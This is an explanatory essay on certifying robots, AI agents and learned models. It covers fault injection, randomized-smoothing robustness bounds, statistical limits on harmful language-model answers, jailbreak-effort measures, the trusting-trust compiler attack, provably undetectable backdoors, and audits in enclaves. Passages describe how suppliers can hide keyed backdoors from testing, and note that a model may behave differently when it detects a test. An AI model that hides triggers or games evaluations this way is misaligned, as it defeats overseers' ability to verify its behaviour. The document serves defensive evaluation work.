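Software uses the value *not a number* (NaN) for the result of a meaningless calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, and checking whether NaN is greater than a number always gives "no". In one robot that Hutchison and colleagues tested, the software compared the current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, this check never showed that the robot was too fast, so the robot kept accelerating.

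Suppose a delivery robot has a planner that sets its speed ten times a second. If the estimated speed is above 2 metres per second, the planner slows the robot down; otherwise it raises the commanded speed by 0.1. The safety requirement is that the command must never exceed 2.5. A test could go like this:

1. The robot is driving at 1.8 metres per second. The tester replaces one speed reading with NaN.
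2. The planner averages each new reading with its previous estimate to smooth out noise. The new estimate is (1.8 + NaN) / 2, which is NaN.
3. The next reading is correct, but the planner averages it with NaN, so the estimate stays NaN from then on.
4. The planner asks whether the estimate is above 2. The answer is "no", so it raises the command to 1.9, then 2.0, and so on.
5. After eight steps, less than a second later, the command reaches 2.6 and the monitor reports a violation.

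The tester can then repeat the run with fewer changes until only the necessary ones are left, which in this case means one field in one message. Developers could fix the bug by rejecting any reading that isn't an ordinary number. They could also reverse the check and let the robot accelerate only if the estimate is at most 2, because the comparison would again be false for NaN and the robot would slow down. The monitor must also handle NaN correctly. It would have missed the violation too if it had checked whether the estimated speed was above 2.5.

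Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks of this kind would have prevented most of the bugs. Checks on individual values would have prevented 58, and checks that values agree with each other would have prevented another 40. The remaining 14 would have needed something else.

### How developers responded

Developers fixed most of the bugs that broke rules the testers had inferred from documentation. But in one case they dismissed a report that a robot arm could receive an enormous negative angle and hit its own base, because they thought the input was implausible. They fixed the bug only after they accidentally triggered it on the real robot a few weeks later, which badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

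Their doubt had some basis, because a value that testers insert deep inside a system may never occur there in practice. Deborah Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020) developed a way to check this in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*. They first make a single program fail, then work out which input values cause the failure, and then search for inputs to the whole robot that would produce those values.

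In a test on the Husky, a commercial rover, part of the navigation software crashed when the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large. Working backwards from the crash, the researchers found that ordinary destinations in one strip of the map could cause it. A list of strange values would not have included those destinations, and random testing would have needed about 60,000 attempts for a 90% chance of finding one. The example is slightly artificial because the researchers had changed the code to use these map updates. An unmodified Husky ignores them, so outside inputs can't trigger the bug.

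### What a failed or passed test proves

One failure disproves the claim that a robot stays within its speed limit for any sensor input. The tester can give the developers a log of the messages, which they can often replay. But the failure does not prove that the whole system is unsafe, because another part may handle the error or the robot may stop.

A pass is much weaker evidence. For the X-ray software, 299 correct results supported a claim about the miss rate because the cases were a random sample from real use. Testers chose the list of values for the robot, such as NaN and −1, so even 10,000 passes show only that it handled those inputs in those situations. They don't establish an upper limit on how often the robot will fail in service.

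Fixing every bug that the tests reveal may not help much either. Koopman imagines a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will probably reveal them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing reveals about 1% of them. Fixing those only increases the average distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles.

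Hutchison and colleagues also did not compare ASTAA with other methods, so their study can't show how many bugs ordinary testing would have found. And since ASTAA is not open source, outsiders can't repeat the tests with the same tool.

### Fault injection for learned robots and AI agents

Some recent robot software still accepts NaN ("not a number") inputs. *AgriSense* (2026) describes tests of software for a greenhouse robot. The check on inputs to the robot's neural network rejected all 52 cases of missing, outdated or badly synchronised data, but accepted all 64 inputs with extreme or non-numerical values. Anyone who saw only the 52 rejections could easily have overestimated this check. A separate guard on the robot's controller rejected all 90 faults in its own test, including commands that weren't ordinary numbers.

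Some robots now use models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests such models with faulty hardware settings. When noise in the robot's reported position had no effect, the researchers confirmed that the noise had reached the model. They acknowledge that a real sensor fault would also affect the motor control, so their test understates the problem. Tests that only change messages also miss some faults in the robot's body. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports that robots often drift off course when a joint locks or has more friction, even though the command may be unchanged.

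AI agents, which are language models that act by using tools such as databases, depend on those tools much as a robot depends on its sensors. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults based on problems reported in 1,774 software projects. They ran 25 tasks with two models and three kinds of agent software. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model had six times as many parameters as the smaller one but lost at least as large a share of its score.

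In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault actually occurred, in some cases because the agent never used a tool. Excluding those runs increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%. Counting them as passes would therefore have made the agents look more robust than they were.

Agents are worst at noticing bad data that arrives without an error message. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool visibly failed, but only 48% of those with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Asked for India's current population, three agents gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion as current. Telling the weakest agent to try again raised its success after timeouts from 30% to 100%, but hardly helped with outdated data.

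This corresponds to the "Silent" grade, which Ballista couldn't detect because detecting it requires knowing the right answer. Mazumder and Lia wrote many of the scenarios themselves and tested only one fault at a time, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. Both studies mostly used models much weaker than today's strongest, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the scores.

### What a certifier could require

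Certifiers could start with a published list of fault classes and a reason for including each one. *DesCert* (2022) quotes DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which already requires tests with classes of invalid values and with loops that would run too many times. In robotics, however, *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes testing as fragmented and often ad hoc. Reports from the field can help certifiers choose the faults, but Iannillo and colleagues warn that public reports overrepresent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce and report. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), fixed lists make tests repeatable but may miss faults that depend on context.

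A developer who knows the list of invalid inputs can prepare for it. This is less of a problem than with a fixed set of X-rays, because software that rejects every NaN has really improved. It is a bigger problem for faults that depend on timing or the robot's situation, so the certifier should choose new timings and situations for each test.

The developer should also have to state which messages, fields and operating modes the tests included and how often each fault actually occurred. Suppose a robot has 40 message fields, 20 awkward values for each, and five modes. Testing one value at a time takes 40 × 20 × 5 = 4,000 runs, or just under three days at a minute each. Testing every combination of values for each pair of fields takes 1.56 million runs, or about three years. A certifier could reasonably require all of the single-value tests and a selection of the pair tests, with reasons for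 the selection.

A test is hard to repeat exactly when a robot's sensors are noisy or a language model's answers vary. Developers should therefore keep the full log, repeat each test several times, and run the same fault again after a repair. For agents, Iannillo and colleagues make the choice of faults repeatable by fixing the random numbers used to select them, although the agents' behaviour still varies.

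The certifier should also record the outcome separately from the system under test. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), an early study that has not been peer reviewed, did this for software that carries out an agent's actions, such as updating a support ticket. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler designs each carried out 117 actions more than once, while the full design repeated none. Xu then removed the step that checks after a crash whether an action has taken effect. The software still repeated no actions, so it would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only repeats. But after all 100 crashes in one test, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

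## Robustness tests of image classifiers and language models

Sending a robot invalid numbers imitates an accident, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that make a system fail. Learned models have many such inputs. An attacker can usually take a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and change the pixels too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier gives a wrong label. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. Tests on random cases don't reveal this weakness, so the X-ray software could get all 299 randomly chosen images right and still fail on a deliberately altered copy of each one.

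### A failed search and a mathematical bound

A certifier can search for adversarial examples or try to prove that none exist. As in the robot tests, finding one disproves the claim that the system is robust, while finding none is much weaker evidence for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an unsuccessful search shows only that a particular attack found nothing. Someone may later invent a better attack, just as burglars learned to bump locks that had passed a test against picking.

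A *robustness bound* is a proof that no change to a particular picture within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer. It covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, so it stays valid as long as the classifier stays the same. Reluplex can prove such bounds exactly for small networks, but in 2019 the networks that recognised everyday photographs were far too large for any exact method.

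### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues got around this problem by not analysing the network at all. Their method, *randomized smoothing*, builds a new classifier around an existing one. Other researchers had already proposed it, but with weaker guarantees. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
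2. Run the existing classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that the existing classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The new, "smoothed" classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within the distance

*R* = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the values below it. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

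The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from a shift of size *d*, and showed that even this one keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ),

where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. In the example, a change of size 0.5 leaves the winning answer with at least 61% of the votes. At 0.64 its guaranteed share drops to 50%, and the guarantee ends there. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because some classifier with the same vote would change its answer just beyond it.

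Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so testers have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to count its votes. They then replaced pA with a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, and pB with 1 minus that limit. If the winner gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, these substitutions reduce the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63.

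Large radii are harder to certify. With σ = 0.5, testers can certify a radius of at most about 0.75 from 100 noisy copies and 1.9 from 100,000, even if all the copies get the same answer.

Smoothing requires no knowledge of the original classifier's design or training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this property "black-box" and says it lets smoothing work with any classifier (2026). A certifier could therefore compute the bound without trusting what the maker says about the model. But the certifier still has to trust the source of the random noise, and needs to know that the maker will sell the tested classifier with the smoothing included, because the guarantee does not cover the original classifier alone.

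### What the radius certifies

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value from dark to bright, or 1,000 values by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps each.

A certificate for one picture therefore means that, with 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within that distance. The confidence applies to each picture separately, so if testers certify 50,000 pictures, as many as 50 of the certificates could be expected to be wrong.

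The certificate doesn't mean the answer is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture would get the largest possible radius each time.

Many harmless changes also lie outside the radius. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Raising each value by one brightness step gives a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Hardly anyone would notice this change, but a bound of 0.64 doesn't cover it. The classifier will probably still classify slightly brighter pictures correctly, but testers need other evidence to show this. The same applies to fog, a different camera or a rotated image.

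Certifying a picture also takes much longer than classifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one large picture. For everyday use, they took the vote from 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, and let the classifier abstain if the result was too close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker may be able to make it abstain more often without breaking the guarantee, so a car or a hospital using it would need a safe response for those cases.

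### Results on ImageNet

Researchers usually compare these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures for which the classifier's answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change to the picture within a given distance.

Cohen and colleagues tested an image classifier on 500 pictures. For 49% of them, they certified that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay the same under any change to the picture within a distance of 0.5. The classifier got 67% of the pictures right when stability wasn't required. No earlier method that came with a proof of stability had worked at this scale.

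Most of the improvement since then has come from removing the noise before classifying the picture. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing classifier with an existing *diffusion model*, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. The combination reached 71% at distance 0.5 without further training.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in this approach. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the cleaned picture can differ noticeably from the original. They trained the classifier on the cases where these errors reduced its accuracy most.

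| Distance | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results state of the art, but they tested only 100 pictures. At distance 1.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 73%. Their ImageNet comparison also leaves out *DensePure* (2022), which cleans each noisy picture several times and takes a majority vote. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 67.0% and 42.2% for DensePure, apparently at distances 1.0 and 2.0, because its figures for Carlini and colleagues' method match those that Hedayatnia and colleagues report at those distances. DensePure and Hedayatnia and colleagues' method are too close to rank on this evidence. DensePure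 took about twelve times as long as plain smoothing.

A little noise gives high accuracy at small distances, but large distances require a lot of noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second model to choose the noise level for each picture. The proof still holds if this choice is stable near the picture, so they certify the choice by smoothing as well. They report relative improvements of 9% to 17% on ImageNet, with about 60% more computation when the classifier is in use.

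Smoothing always leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Other methods avoid this by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. If a score can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance and is 0.3 above the point where the answer would change, the answer stays the same within a distance of 0.3. This guarantee is certain, but developers have to design the network for it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at distance 1.0, 8 percentage points more than earlier methods of this kind but far below the best results with smoothing.

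Computing time also matters in certification. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures by Cohen and colleagues' method takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The paper proposes a second network that predicts the result of the vote, with a calibration step to preserve a statistical guarantee.

### Accuracy or robustness?

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assurance requires a justified limit on how often a system fails. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but say it isn't assurance. A robustness bound alone doesn't provide such a limit either, because it covers only small changes to a single picture.

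The Tempe crash shows that accuracy on ordinary inputs can matter more than robustness. Nobody had tampered with the sensor readings, and the software still failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. Certifying its robustness around each reading could have shown only that it would make the same mistake if the reading were slightly different. Developers who must choose between fixing errors on ordinary roads and certifying robustness to slightly larger changes in the input should usually fix the errors first.

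Robustness bounds are still useful as partial evidence because they rule out every attack up to a certain size, which no number of accurate answers can do. Testers can also combine them with random sampling. For example, they could draw 299 X-rays at random from the hospitals where the software will be used, and pass an image only if the software's answer is correct and certified within distance 0.5. If all 299 pass, testers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the hospitals' images would pass too, and that the software is both correct and stable on at least 98.9% of them, allowing for the one in a thousand certificates that may be wrong.

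This would be a real claim about failures, though only for changes of that size. The ImageNet classifiers fall far short of this standard. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 74% would almost certainly fail within the first 20 pictures. Classifying X-rays with only two possible answers may be easier, but a developer would have to demonstrate that.

### Repeating a harmful request

Distance between inputs is much less useful for text. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and people can ask for the same thing in completely different words. Researchers therefore try to measure how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer.

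A language model generates each word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that one refusal shows only that that answer was safe.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing five models on 313 undisguised harmful requests from a standard collection. First they collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Then they let it choose at random and collected 10,000 answers per request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

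| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request also affected the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 answers. All five models are small and open, so the percentages don't apply to today's strongest systems.

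Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once on each request. The judge must have been more accurate than this on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since it flagged something for only 17.9% of the requests. But it could make more mistakes on another model's answers, so a certifier would have to check a sample of the flagged answers by hand.

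### How sampling limits the probability of harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply a standard statistical method, the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, to a single prompt. If the model gives *n* answers and none is harmful, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, with 99% confidence, is

1 − 0.005^(1/*n*).

For 10,000 harmless answers, this upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.053%. At that rate, a prompt sent a million times could produce about 530 harmful answers. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need about 5.3 million answers, all of them harmless.

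The limit also applies only to the settings used in the test. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt at two *temperatures*, which control how random the model's choices are. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A certificate therefore has to state the temperature, and the company needs a new test if it changes the temperature.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that a rare danger exists, because testers may never see a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. If the judge identifies harmful answers correctly, the true probability of harm is at least this sum. A certifier could therefore reject a model if the sum exceeds the permitted risk, but a low sum wouldn't justify approval, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

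Angell and colleagues use a different shortcut, called *importance sampling*. They take answers from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful ones, and correct for the difference. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. The estimate for the original is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers for a useful estimate. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

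Nazeri and colleagues criticise such methods because they produce estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. If the altered copy rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Importance sampling is therefore better for finding weaknesses and comparing versions than for certifying that a risk is below a limit.

### From one prompt to many

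A company can't certify every prompt separately, and a result for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They also used statistics for extreme events to predict the average and worst-case risk for new requests, based on the ones they had tested. But this method assumes that the new requests resemble the tested ones.

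*BEAVER* (2025) has testers first define a distribution of prompts, which should include different instructions, rewordings and known attacks. They draw prompts from it at random and use a program to calculate limits on the probability of a harmful answer to each one. A prompt counts as risky if this probability is above a chosen threshold. Testers use the share of risky prompts in the sample to make a statistical claim about the whole distribution.

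One test checked whether language models would reveal email addresses from a leaked collection of messages from the energy company Enron. A prompt counted as risky if the model had a more than 10% chance of revealing an address. With 300 prompts, the confidence intervals for five models overlapped, so the test could not show that any of them leaked less than the others. Overlap is unsurprising with this many prompts, because if half of them are risky, the 95% interval for the share of risky prompts runs from about 44% to 56%.

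If none of the 300 prompts were risky, testers could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the distribution is risky. But a certificate that reported only the 1% would be badly misleading, because a prompt counts as "not risky" in this test even if the model leaks an address in up to one in ten of its answers.

The larger problem is the choice of prompt distribution. As with the proposal to certify chatbots on typical first prompts, a result from random prompts doesn't predict how well a model withstands a deliberate search for harmful ones. The bound is still useful for harm that ordinary users might meet by accident, which a company could test for by sampling real conversations. For deliberate misuse, certifiers need to know how hard it is to find a prompt that causes harm.

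### Measuring safeguards by expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way of getting past a model's safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the effort required for certain kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

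This is the same kind of measure as the ten minutes for which a certified lock had to resist picking. A buyer can use it to judge how much work an attack takes, which a percentage of refused prompts does not show. Forty times more work may discourage somebody who is only curious, but several hours is not much for a determined criminal, and the Institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

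The comparison with locks is also limited because a burglar has to pick each lock again, whereas someone who spends several hours finding a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others. Evaluators therefore have to consider both how long the first success takes and how quickly the company can notice and block the jailbreak.

The time a team needs to break a model also depends heavily on its skill, tools and access to the model, and can vary with luck. A certificate would have to state these conditions and report more than one attempt. Even if five independent teams of similar skill all fail to break the model in 40 hours, the 95% upper limit on another such team's chance of succeeding in that time is still about 45%. If the teams use the same ideas, their attempts are not independent and the evidence is weaker still.

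### Who should design the tests

Defences that passed their developers' own tests have often failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Even an honest developer tends to test a defence against the attacks it was built to stop, and the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against someone who has studied it to find what it misses.

The people who run certification tests should therefore be independent of the developer and have an interest in finding failures. They need to know how the defence works, because a real attacker may find out and has much more time. They also need permission to change their methods during the test, and the developer shouldn't decide when they stop. A laboratory that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to stop early. Under the Common Criteria, for example, vendors looked for lenient laboratories.

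Fixed tests are useful for comparing products and checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But developers can prepare for them, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A product that does well on fixed tests should therefore also have to pass tests adapted to it before it is certified.

Adapted tests are harder to compare because teams work differently, so the certificate should record the testers' experience, access and hours, and the kinds of harm they looked for. Testers can give the developer the details of a successful attack without publishing them. If the developer then changes the defence, the testers need time to study the new version, because repeating the old attack would show only whether the developer had blocked it.

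## Checking a model without trusting its supplier

An independent team can find weaknesses that an honest developer overlooked, but a dishonest supplier could build in a weakness and hide it from every test. Programmers faced this problem with ordinary software decades ago and found a partial solution.

### The compiler that hid its own changes

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into the *binary* that a computer runs. Security evaluators often read the source code and assume that the binary does the same thing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how this assumption can fail. Ken Thompson gave the lecture when he received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on the Unix operating system. He had changed a compiler in two ways:

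1. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for every account.
2. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both changes again.

Thompson could then delete both changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but compiling them again would put the secret password back. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and said that other tools or even hardware could hide the same trick. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

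Wheeler's paper describes a way to detect such an attack. Suppose a company supplies a compiler, A, together with its source code, and the tester has a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. The tester uses T to compile A's source code. The result, B, should behave exactly as the source code specifies, although its binary looks different from A's because T translates differently.
2. The tester uses B to compile A's source code again, which gives C.
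3. The tester compares C with A, bit by bit.

The tester first checks that A reproduces itself when it compiles its own source code. If it does, and A matches its source code, then C must be identical to A, because A and B follow the same rules and translate the same source code into the same binary. If A contains Thompson's changes, C lacks them and the two differ.

A match shows that the source code describes the binary accurately. Somebody still has to read the source code, and the tester has to trust that T doesn't contain the same attack. This is a much smaller assumption than trusting A, because two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same hidden attack by accident. Two perception systems in a car, by contrast, can fail together because they find the same situations hard. Other people can also repeat the check with other compilers.

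### Backdoors that testers can't find

A learned model has no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is its training data, the training program and the random numbers that training starts from. To repeat the training, a tester would have to pay for it again, and rounding differences between computers could change the result.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest supplier can hide a *backdoor*, a secret way to control the answers, in a model it sells. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model to decide who gets a loan. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The supplier could then sell this service to applicants.

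They proved two main results, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see:

- **The tester can only ask the model questions.** A supplier can put a backdoor into any model so that no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the original and the altered model disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security already does.
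- **The tester also sees the weights and the training data.** For certain simple training methods, the supplier can run the agreed program on the agreed data and change only how it chooses the random numbers. No efficient program can then tell the altered model from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. For one of the methods, these are problems on lattices, which newer encryption methods also rely on.

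Passing tests can't exclude such a backdoor because almost no ordinary input triggers it. Suppose the X-ray software reports "healthy" whenever the last bits of 64 particular pixels form a secret pattern. A random image has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching, so a test of a billion random images has about a 1 in 18 billion chance of triggering the backdoor. The software could pass the test on 299 random cases, and the resulting claim about its average miss rate would be true, but someone who knew the pattern could still make it miss disease in any patient they chose.

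The second result applies to models built from random features and to networks with a single hidden layer, not to the large networks behind today's language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended it to a class of neural networks and language models under strong cryptographic assumptions. The 2026 paper also claims backdoors that no detector could find, even with unlimited computing power. These results aren't evidence that suppliers plant backdoors, and testers may well find a clumsy one. But if a search finds nothing, a certifier still can't conclude that the model has no backdoor.

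The supplier may not know about the weakness, because an outsider who adds manipulated examples to the training data can sometimes plant one too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper also considers defenses that don't require detecting the backdoor. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose. This would help a buyer who only needs the supplier's computing power, but it is much harder if the buyer also depends on the supplier to decide how to train the model. The buyer could instead train the finished model a little further, but the backdoors based on digital signatures survive this.

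A third option is to add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This would defeat the pattern in the X-ray example. Changing the last bit of 64 pixel values moves the picture by a distance of at most √64 / 255, or about 0.03, so a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of 0.5 would give the same output with or without it. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

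*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing. A supplier who wants a wrong answer for one input can also make the model wrong on all nearby inputs. Smoothing then fails because the model gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy of that input.

Their own method avoids the input and others close to it. They compare it to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 999, starting again at 0 after 999, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. The user wants to know 200 + 300 and suspects somebody has tampered with that particular sum.

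1. The user picks a random number, say 450.
2. The calculator works out 200 + 450 = 650 and 300 − 450 = 850 (since −150 becomes 850).
3. It adds the two results: 650 + 850 = 500 (since 1,500 becomes 500).

The calculator never receives the suspicious question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the correct result appears in a majority of the runs about 99% of the time.

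The trick works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. For learned models, Goldwasser and Shafer's team proved similar guarantees where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as a shallow decision tree. The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the supplier's honesty. But nobody has shown that diagnoses from X-rays, let alone good answers to a chatbot's users, follow such a simple formula or rule. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. It also cites Christiano and colleagues, who used a different definition and found that a defence is possible in some cases but not in others.

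For now, a guard that doesn't depend on the model, like the one that keeps the drone inside its fence, is often the better protection.

### Whether customers get the model that passed

Even an honest test is useless to customers if the company then runs a different model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) notes that a provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model. A company could also make a safer but less capable version of its model, publish that version's safety results, and then sell the more capable original. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

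A *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, helps to prevent this. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the tested model, the company can't later claim that a different file passed. But customers can't see the file on the company's servers, so they need evidence that the file with this hash produced their answers.

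### An audit inside a protected enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for auditing a model whose developer won't show anyone its weights. The auditor won't show the developer the test questions, because the developer could train on them. The audit has to run on rented computers whose operator neither side trusts.

It uses an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about which program is running in the enclave. The audit works as follows:

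1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test. The program that will run it in the enclave is public, so anyone can check it.
2. The enclave starts this program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links the key to the program.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
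4. The enclave decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the test.
5. It releases only the total score. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The company can later use another enclave to run the model for customers. This enclave first compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Customers receive each answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the question, the model and the audit result.

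Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit on Amazon's enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, which they compressed to fit into memory. They used 500 questions from each of three standard collections, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and measured the cost per token (a word or part of a word).

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
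| Enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. A test with ten million tokens would cost about $580 and take two months in one enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU.

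Most of this delay comes from the ordinary processors. On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't measured this.

The procedure also lets a company audit a compressed model and then offer customers the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This weakens the evidence considerably. In the tests, the compressed model answered 51% of the knowledge questions correctly and the full model 59%, though the gap was partly due to other settings. The two could also differ in how often they give harmful answers, so a certifier should test the version that customers will use.

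### Proving a test result with mathematics

A company can also prove a test result without special hardware by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In South and colleagues' system, the statement is roughly, "We have weights with this hash, and with them the model gives these answers to these questions."

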